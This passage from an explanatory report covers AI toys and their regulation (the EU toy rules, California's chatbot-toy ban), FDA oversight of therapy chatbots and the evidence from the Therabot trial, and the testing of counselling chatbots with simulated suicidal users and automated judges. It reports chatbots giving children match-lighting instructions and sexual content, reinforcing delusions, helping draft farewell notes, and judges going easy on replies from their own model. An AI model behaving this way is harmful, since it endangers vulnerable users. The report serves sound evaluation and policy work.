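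| Model supplier | The text it receives, often without knowing the child's age | The model's training and safeguards; whether the other companies may use it |

An auditor should start by testing the finished toy, because a failure can arise at any step. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a violent video game, and started talking about the game. Testing the language model alone would not have found this, because the error was in the speech recognition.

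The auditor needs records from all three companies to find the cause of a failure. Kumma's instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by Mistral, a French company, while its most explicit sexual replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for Californian lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Kumma as running on GPT-4o and quotes the match instructions without mentioning Mistral. An auditor who relied on it to trace those instructions would investigate OpenAI instead of Mistral.

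The supplier has the most control over the model but may know little about the toy. OpenAI told PIRG that companies using its models must keep minors safe, that it gives them tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors for violations. PIRG could not determine whether toy companies must use those tools. In December, OpenAI was still checking whether Alilo used its models. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, but toy companies were offering its technology to children that young.

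Updates make it harder to divide responsibility between the toy maker and the model supplier. When the supplier replaces the model behind a bear that is already in a child's bedroom, the toy maker may first hear of a problem from a parent. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes and let the toy maker stay on the tested version while it tests the new one. That would help for a while, but suppliers retire old models, and a plush bear can easily outlast several of them. The auditor should therefore check what the toy does when its approved model is no longer available, and the safest behaviour is probably to stop talking.

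### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) replaces the current toy directive from 1 August 2030. Shops may keep selling toys that reached the market under the old rules before that date.

In the preamble to the EU's toy safety law, lawmakers ask manufacturers to consider the health risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health "where appropriate". The article that makes a safety assessment compulsory lists chemical, physical, electrical and similar hazards, but not mental health. It also requires makers of AI toys to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's public summary, *Toy safety*, gives mental health as an example of what this means.

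The general safety requirement would be more useful against a toy like Kumma. It prohibits toys that endanger a child's health or safety in intended or foreseeable use, and authorities can act against a dangerous toy even if it meets all the specific requirements. But lawmakers set no specific requirements for AI hazards, leaving those to the AI Act. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* notes that the AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. It is doubtful whether Kumma's match instructions would count as encouragement, because they came with a warning never to play with matches alone.

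An outside body must examine a toy if harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant safety requirements the maker identified in its own assessment. A maker may therefore have to pay for an examination if it lists harmful conversation as a hazard, but can approve its own toy if it overlooks that hazard. The preamble suggests an even weaker rule, under which standards need to cover only the specific requirements. None of those concern AI, so even a maker that lists the hazard might then avoid the examination.

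The regulation covers digital changes after sale. Its definition of a substantial modification is broader than the one for machines, because an unplanned change that makes the toy more dangerous counts even if the toy needs no new protective device. Whoever makes such a change and puts the toy on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. Parents who switch the model themselves do not become manufacturers. It is unclear whether a model supplier, which sells no toys, would take on these duties. A toy maker could also argue that it had always planned for updates. But the toy must remain safe throughout its foreseeable period of use, so it is not enough for the toy maker to show that the software was safe on the day of sale.

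### California's ban

California has chosen to ban these toys temporarily instead of testing them. Governor Newsom signed the toy-chatbot bill on 10 September 2026, after it passed the state Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate unanimously. Nobody may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The text gives no start date, but under California's usual rule the ban would begin on 1 January 2027, which fits the four years mentioned by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author.

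The ban covers physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so labelling a toy 13+ would not exempt it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Toys that families already own will keep working, and their software can still change.

The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A maker could argue that a toy with almost no memory, like Miko 3, falls outside this definition. A child might be less likely to become emotionally attached to such a toy, but the toy could still tell the child where to find matches.

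Padilla wants the pause to give lawmakers time to develop safety rules. That is a reasonable use of four years, but the law does not require anyone to write them. California has separately made audits compulsory for companion chatbots that children use.

### The industry's case

The toy company Curio told CapRadio (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026) that it supports clearer industry standards and independent evaluation. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Curio has worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety. In a survey of 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight, 49% had bought a toy with a built-in chatbot or were considering it.

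The technology industry's main argument is that broad bans also take away useful products. Newsday reports that the industry cited AI tutors and programs that could detect early signs of dyslexia when it opposed an earlier Californian bill on chatbots for minors, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. PIRG itself mentions a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. These benefits deserve some weight, but they come from tools with a specific educational purpose, so they are weak evidence for putting a general-purpose chatbot in a toy.

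The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the signed text does not include that condition. The Civil Justice Association of California warned that an unclear definition of "toy" would lead to lawsuits. Lawmakers later lowered the age limit from 18 to 16 and restricted the definition to physical products, which partly addresses that concern.

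Testing doesn't have to be very expensive. At $40 an hour, the 400 one-hour conversations would cost $16,000 in wages, or $1.60 per toy if the company sold 10,000 of them. If the model changed every month and had to be retested the same way each time, the cost would rise to about $19 per toy over a year, nearly a fifth of Kumma's price. Toy makers would then have a good reason to choose a supplier that changes its model less often.

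## Therapy chatbots as medical devices: what a clinical trial can and cannot show

Under American law, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and its maker normally has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. A chatbot that gives identical replies but is sold as a way to unwind after work usually counts as a wellness product, and nobody outside the company has to check it.

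### The maker's stated purpose

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body in certain other ways. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. Some products are legally devices, but FDA does not enforce its device requirements for them because the risk is low, such as an app that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with a psychiatric diagnosis when they feel more anxious.

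FDA can infer a chatbot's intended use from what its maker says and how the maker designs and distributes it, so a disclaimer does not settle which group the chatbot belongs to. If a company trained a chatbot on therapy sessions and advertised it to people leaving psychiatric hospitals, FDA could reasonably treat it as a device even with "not therapy" in the small print. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because its maker built it for everything from recipes to computer code and does not sell it as a treatment, but many people use it as one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to language models for mental health.

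Most products have therefore stayed outside FDA's review. There are tens of thousands of mental health apps, but by November 2025 FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health. None of them used AI, although FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices for other purposes.

FDA held a public meeting on therapy chatbots on 6 November 2025, and speakers disagreed about whether the line between wellness products and medical devices makes sense. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said such products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, replied in effect that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly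 from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman has the better argument, because someone who downloads an app to sleep better may write to it about suicide three weeks later, and a bad reply is just as dangerous whatever the maker's stated purpose.

Even for a device, the amount of checking depends on the legal route. The FDA requires the most evidence for high-risk devices. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo procedure, and later products can enter the market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. Zuckerman called the equivalence route inappropriate for therapy chatbots. Two chatbots with the same purpose can reply very differently to the same message, so a good trial of one is weak evidence about the other.

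In Britain, too, the makers of some medical devices can declare for themselves that their products comply, without any outside examination. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 allow this for ordinary devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, while devices in higher classes need an outside body's approval. A therapy chatbot in class I could therefore carry the mark of a medical device even if only its maker had tested how it replies to a suicidal user.

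### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. They first trained it on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but it gave unsafe or ineffective replies. They then had experts write new training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

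*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. About 95% of those given access used the app. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours on it.

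Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list after both four and eight weeks.

The 51% is the change in people who used the chatbot, measured before and after. Some of them would have felt better anyway, because people often sign up for a trial when they are at their worst. The chatbot's effect is the difference between their improvement and that of the people on the waiting list, so it is smaller than 51% if the waiting-list group also improved.

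A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People with the app expect it to help and get daily attention from it, while people on the list know they are getting nothing. FDA notes that many participants in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so researchers often give the control group a sham app that looks the same and takes as much time but leaves out the therapy. The Therabot trial had no sham app, so it shows that getting Therabot was better than waiting, but not how much of the benefit came from what Therabot said.

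Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. That comparison relies on studies of other patients, because the trial had no group treated by human therapists. Heinz and colleagues say future research should include one.

### The staff behind the chatbot

A separate program checked participants' messages to Therabot for signs of a crisis and could show a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also read all the messages in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

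Thirteen corrections can seem few or many, depending on whether they are compared with the number of replies or the number of users. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But if each correction concerned a different person, about one user in eight got a reply that needed correcting. An auditor should ask for both figures, since a company would probably advertise the first.

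The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with attentive staff. If 100,000 people used Therabot in the same way, staff would have to read about 25 million messages and step in about 26,000 times. A company might instead use software to choose which messages staff read, but the trial did not test that system, and its safety would depend heavily on what the software missed. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said after the trial that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

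*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review from May 2026, describes Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous it found. Most other studies in the review reported no human monitoring during the intervention.

### What 106 users can show about a rare harm

Suppose a therapy chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, for example by encouraging a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened. A trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁶) of including no users harmed in this way.

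*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, reports that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. Staff may have prevented harm through the trial's 15 safety interventions. By the rule of three, observing no adverse events among 106 users puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the adverse event rate at about 28 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users with no adverse events.

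Even 3,000 users would not be enough if the harm also happens to people who don't use the chatbot. Some people with depression attempt suicide whatever treatment they get, so researchers have to compare rates between groups. If a chatbot doubled the share of people who attempted suicide during the trial, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is more than 200 times as many people as the Therabot trial had.

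These calculations also apply only if the participants resemble later users. Trials often leave out the people at greatest risk. *Breaking Barriers* mentions that a hospital pilot of an AI system excluded people with active psychosis, but app stores do not screen their customers. An eight-week trial is also too short to show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot every night for two years.

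A trial like this can therefore give fairly good evidence that symptoms improve, because many participants improve and researchers can measure symptoms in all of them. For rare harms, it can show only that the product is not very dangerous.

### Later trials and reviews

Later trials have used tougher comparisons, with mixed results. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) divided 185 adults between a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. The therapy chatbot's users did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but there were no significant differences between the groups. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation or larger, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Its results do not support a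 manufacturer's claim that a specialised chatbot is better than ChatGPT.

A trial in university students with psychological distress had a more favourable result. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that anxiety was lower after 12 weeks with an AI platform than with face-to-face group therapy. Group therapy is a much harder comparison than a waiting list, but the result may not hold for patients with severe depression or against individual therapy.

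A trial would have to compare versions of the same product with and without the language model to find out what the model adds. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes such a trial with Woebot, a self-help chatbot. For two weeks, 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules, and neither they nor the researchers knew who had which. The design is well suited to this question. But with only 81 users of the AI version and no follow-up, the trial could not rule out a serious harm rate as high as 3.7%, even if none of them were seriously harmed.

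*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials that compared chatbots with any kind of control, which gives a steadier estimate of the benefit than a single trial. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the pooled effect as 0.31 standard deviations on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. The effect on depression is small but useful: about 62 of every 100 chatbot users end up less depressed than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 if chatbots made no difference. However, 35 of the 39 trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because people almost always know whether they are talking to a chatbot. There were also signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

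Other reviews disagree about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* finds an effect of 0.40 on depression but practically none on anxiety.

Many of the pooled trials also tested chatbots that follow scripts, as Hello Barbie did, so they show little about the safety of language models. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, published in December 2025, concludes that rule-based chatbots have a modest effect on depression but that robust evidence for those built on language models is still lacking.

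Hua, Siddals and Ma reviewed 160 studies and found that, among those of language-model chatbots, 16% tested whether symptoms improved and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. The 16% is widely repeated as the share of these chatbots that have undergone rigorous clinical testing, but the review counted studies, not products. The share of products tested for symptom improvement is almost certainly lower, as SmarterArticles points out, because most apps never appear in a journal.

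Research on harm is further behind. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and found 22 types of harm in the theoretical ones, from false information and flattery to emotional dependence and the sudden shutdown of a chatbot someone relied on. They could not say how often most of these harms occur. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives bad answers, but not how those answers affect real users, who might follow dangerous advice or ignore it.

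The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. A company could cite this as evidence that its product attracts unhappy users but does not cause their unhappiness. That may be partly true, but having more unhappy users makes good crisis replies more important.

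### What FDA's advisers wanted

At the November 2025 meeting, FDA asked its outside advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. The patient uses it alone at home. Each time FDA made the case harder, the advisers' answers became stricter, according to the summary in FDA's minutes.

| Proposed use | What the advisers wanted |
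|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | A better comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and a first stage under clinicians' supervision |
| Without prescription, for people who already have the diagnosis | Mild cases only, proof of diagnosis, long-term safety data, and results as good as under supervision |
| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop when the chatbot is uncertain |
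| The same for several conditions involving sadness | A very high standard of evidence and years of further research |
| For patients aged 21 or younger | Large trials in young people, strict limits on use, and continuous oversight by clinicians |

The advisers also wanted trials to measure more than symptom scores. A patient's score can improve while the patient still can't work or leave the house, so they asked for evidence on daily functioning. They also asked for the false negative rate, meaning how often the chatbot misses a real danger. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run the trials of products that work without a doctor, and that these trials should last a substantial time. Such trials would clearly improve on a company's own four-week test, but they would not solve the problem of the 23,500 people.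 The advisers did not set a number of participants or an acceptable rate of harm.

For human oversight, the advisers wanted a doctor to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, because a physical illness or drug use can cause similar symptoms. Doctor and patient should also agree beforehand on what to do if the symptoms get worse, and the app could have a single button for reaching help. These measures depend on someone being available to respond. One member asked how to stop companies from claiming human oversight with far too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs a company whose app relies on licensed counsellors, answered that regulators must require enough counsellors for the number of users. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts, so an auditor should check how quickly a person responds to an alert as well as whether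 the software sends one.

The label should make clear that the user is talking to an AI. It should state who may prescribe the product, for which condition, and what evidence supports it, and include crisis information and a warning against overuse. Several members also thought naming the underlying language model could be useful. That information would have helped the journalists who investigated the returning teddy bear. But Zuckerman doubted that patients like the one in FDA's example, who has already refused a doctor's advice to see a therapist, would heed a warning on a screen.

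The advisers' opinions do not bind FDA. Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, and several more trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to eventually bring Therabot to patients.

### Updates under a change control plan

A therapy chatbot's model may be replaced before a trial of it ends. FDA's main way of handling this is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The maker includes the plan in its application, and if FDA accepts it, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

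Suppose a maker wants to retrain its suicidal-message detector every month. Its plan might allow new training examples but no change to the replies, and require each version to recognise all 3,000 test messages from people in crisis. By the rule of three, a version that passed would have a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 for messages of that kind, with 95% confidence. If a version failed, the maker would keep the old one. Extending the product from depression to eating disorders as well would normally require a new application, because that changes what the product is for.

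Such a plan works well for a part that has one job and a quick test. It works much less well when a supplier replaces the language model, because every reply may change, including the ordinary ones that are supposed to relieve depression. The maker can rerun the 3,000 crisis messages overnight, but repeating the trial would take at least eight weeks. It could give the new model to a few hundred users first and compare their symptom scores with those of users on the old one. That might reveal a large loss of benefit within two months, though not a new harm that affects one user in 1,000.

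FDA says it would look at how precisely the plan describes each change to adaptive software, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance afterwards. The maker would also have to tell users about automatic changes, and may have to notify someone if the chatbot departs from its intended function.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should do the continuous testing. Jacobson thought developers should do it, with FDA auditing their process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part. Leo Celi and a colleague from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that makers give outside researchers a direct software connection to the chatbot so they could test it at any time. Jacobson's arrangement is cheaper and probably more realistic for an agency with limited staff. But like the audits of Waymo's procedures, it would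 not produce an independent estimate of the failure rate. A software connection would let outside researchers make that estimate at little cost to the maker.

### Monitoring after the sale

No affordable trial can measure the rarest harms, so most evidence about them has to come from actual use. American law requires device makers to report certain injuries and malfunctions, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The advisers also wanted makers to watch for declining performance, excessive use and a gradual drift into unapproved uses.

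Reports alone can make a product look far safer than it is. If 200,000 people use a chatbot that seriously harms one in 1,000, there are 200 victims. If one case in twenty leads to a report, the FDA receives ten reports, which suggests a rate of one in 20,000. Many cases will go unreported because a user who dies cannot report the harm, and the family may not know about the chatbot. An auditor would therefore need the company's conversation logs and a way to find out what happened to users afterwards, such as a follow-up call to everyone who mentioned suicide.

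Logs are useful, but they cannot establish cause on their own. OpenAI has estimated from its own data that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. That estimate does not measure whether the conversations made them better or worse, which would require comparing them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT. A maker that keeps its product outside device law also has no duty under that law to report injuries.

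### The case for prohibition

Diel and colleagues note that several American states now restrict the use of AI for mental health. These states did not wait for better evidence. Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

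Supporters of a ban can make a strong case from the evidence above. In the most encouraging trial, staff read every message, so its results may not apply to a product without that supervision. Nobody knows how often these chatbots cause serious harm, and finding out through ordinary use means that some people get hurt first. A human therapist can lose their licence, but responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes remains poorly defined, as one of FDA's advisers warned. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that FDA's authorisation might make things worse for victims, because a company could use it as a defence in court.

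The main argument for comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is that many people have no therapist to go to. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the popularity of chatbots partly to a shortage of providers and to an insurance system that leaves many Americans without affordable care. Dartmouth quotes Jacobson's figure of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. Almost three quarters of the people who received Therabot were getting no other treatment. For them, the waiting list is the right comparison because the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment.

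This reply deserves more weight in some places than in others. SmarterArticles cites World Health Organization figures showing that in low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety get any care. In England, people referred to the public talking-therapy service typically start treatment within about three weeks, so adults with milder problems would lose much less from a ban there.

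The reply also depends on the rate of serious harm. If the pooled effect of 0.31 is accurate, giving a chatbot to 1,000 people without care would leave about 120 more of them better off than the average untreated person. Many legislators would reject that benefit if the chatbot also led to one death per 1,000 users, but most would probably accept it at one death per 100,000. No trial so far can distinguish between those two rates. The advisers also worried about fairness, since poor patients might end up with chatbots while everyone else continued to see human therapists.

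A more practical objection to the bans is that, like device law, they depend on what companies say about their products. Nevada's ban targets the claim to provide care. It is easy to apply to a company that runs trials and openly offers its chatbot as a treatment, but a company that sells a "friend who listens" can argue that it offers no therapy. People who lose access to the first product may well turn to the second, or to a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker never had to test it as a treatment.

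## Testing counselling chatbots with simulated patients

Researchers test counselling chatbots with simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a user with a given condition. The simulated patient talks to the chatbot, and another language model, the automated judge, scores the conversation against a written rubric. They do this because an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve sending hundreds of suicidal people to an untested chatbot to count its bad replies, and a clinical trial of affordable size would miss the rarer bad replies.

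### From a profile to a score

VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is a free, public test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The test starts with 100 user profiles, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The team assigned other traits at random, such as age, isolation and willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts. Language models wrote parts of the biographies and some typical phrases, and clinicians checked the results.

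Next, a language model plays each profile in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The first simulated users were not very convincing because they wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, described their own moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told the model to match its language to the profile and to leave when the chatbot stopped being useful. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration.

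The judge reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. They cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. In each area, the questions start with the most serious failures. The first failure the judge finds determines the rating, which is either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure. The developer can see which question the chatbot failed.

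For the item on asking about risk, suppose a simulated user writes that she has given her dog to her sister and that everyone will manage fine without her. One chatbot replies that parting with a pet is hard and asks how the dog is settling in. The reply is kind, but the judge should rate it "high potential for harm" because she may be saying goodbye and the chatbot didn't ask about suicide. A second chatbot gets the same rating for writing, "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", because the wording encourages her to say no. A third asks directly whether she is thinking about ending her life. It gets "best practice" on this item, provided it doesn't keep repeating the question without a reason. It could still fail in another area, for example by not telling her where to get help in a crisis.

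A full run has two conversations per profile and costs about $220 for each chatbot. Clinicians have to rate some of the same transcripts to check the judge's scores before anyone relies on them.

### Whether clinicians agree with the judge, and with one another

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, carried out this check on an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten profiles. They generated 90 conversations with three chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation in all five areas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Researchers commonly accept 0.70 or more as reliable.

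But in a quarter of the 450 ratings, one of the three clinicians dissented. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm" for the same conversation. The judge caught only 77% to 85% of the failures that most clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm, depending on which language model did the judging.

An auditor can allow for such misses if they are random. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a test in which it finds none puts the upper confidence bound at 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*. But if the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, such as the chatbot gently agreeing that a user's situation is hopeless, running more conversations won't reveal it.

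The rating "high potential for harm" also covers very different failures. The judge gave it to half of the 90 conversations because the chatbot did not ask whether the user was suicidal or safe, and to only two because the chatbot had shared information about possible methods. An auditor should report these failures separately, because a chatbot that rarely asks about safety and one that sometimes shares information about methods could receive the rating about equally often.

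All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, an American mental health company that funded the study. The study's authors also work for the company and hold shares in it. The clinicians had also trained together on the rubric. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that having a shared employer may have inflated the agreement.

Agreement was much lower among doctors without that common background. To test SIM-VAIL, an audit framework described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (February 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues recruited 27 doctors online to rate single replies from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). The correlation between two doctors' ratings was only 0.41, while the correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. This is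 fair, but it is a low standard when clinicians agree so weakly. Only ten of the doctors named a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who scored whole conversations agreed more closely with the judge (0.73), but had helped to design the test.

Some of the disagreement comes from the subject itself. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, writes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the appropriate response is not always clear. Belli and colleagues expect their rubric to change as clinicians' views of good practice develop. An auditor could partly address this by reporting two failure rates, one for replies that every clinician rejected and one that also includes disputed replies.

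### What the tests found

Weilnhammer and colleagues built their 30 profiles by pairing each of five vulnerabilities with each of six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). The intents included getting approval for a risky plan and becoming close to the chatbot. Each profile had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated users tried to provoke bad replies, but were not allowed to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm or violence.

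The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their behaviour also got worse as conversations went on, as the teddy bear Kumma's did. Often the problem was a reply that would normally be supportive. Telling people that their feelings make sense can comfort them after a break-up, but it can strengthen their fear if they believe the neighbours are spying on them. When the researchers replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's replies stayed somewhat safer for at least the next five turns.

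On the ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the simulated users, and another Claude model had been the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other chatbot's score in the original test. In a separate check, judges were more lenient towards replies from the same model as the judge. An auditor should therefore choose a judge from a different company than the chatbot's developer.

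The nine models in this test lacked the instructions and filters that companies add to finished products. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out much of what shapes a companion chatbot, such as the character it plays. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested finished products through their public interfaces. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

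The researchers wrote six profiles, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and placed each at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide without a plan, and planning it. Each of eight chatbots had ten 20-turn conversations with each profile at each stage, for a total of 960 conversations. Three of the chatbots were characters on Character.AI, where users create chatbots with their own personalities. The judge counted red flags, such as confirming a user's hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care or helping with a suicide plan.

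| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags, thinking about suicide | Average red flags, planning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika, a companion app | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 became safer when the danger was more obvious, while the companion apps and Grok became more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest share of conversations with five or more red flags, 10%, although 46.7% contained at least one. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may notice more when a user talks openly about a plan. That could explain part of the increase for the companion apps, but not the decrease for GPT-5.5.

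Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, so it would have scored fairly well on a test that only checked whether a chatbot notices danger. An auditor also has to check what the chatbot does after noticing it.

The weakest part of this study is the judge. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but nobody compared the judge's scores with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the red flag that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage. Liao and colleagues revised the rubric after the review. A mediocre judge probably could not produce the whole gap between 10% and 92.5%, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 (12 of 120 conversations) and GPT-5.5 (20 of 120) could easily be chance.

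### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced all nine that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested. They have also replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the three models in the VERA-MH validation study. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model either.

The largest recent test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI models behave. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some urged the user to get support and wrote the note in the same reply, which would pass a judge that only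 looked for a crisis number.

Rosebud, which makes an AI journaling app, reports scores for some of the newest models in *Introducing CARE*. It sends each model five messages that hint at suicidal intent or disguise it, ten times each. GPT-6 Astra failed critically in 18% of its 50 replies and Claude Opus 5 in 8%. Grok 4.7 had no critical failures, an improvement on Grok 4's 60%. However, each test is a single message, so the results do not show how Grok 4.7 behaves after twenty turns.

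A newer model is not always safer. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, failed in only 4% of its replies. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own website. A company that builds a counselling chatbot on the same model would have to write and test its own instructions, so auditors would learn fairly little about that company's product from an audit of Anthropic's website.

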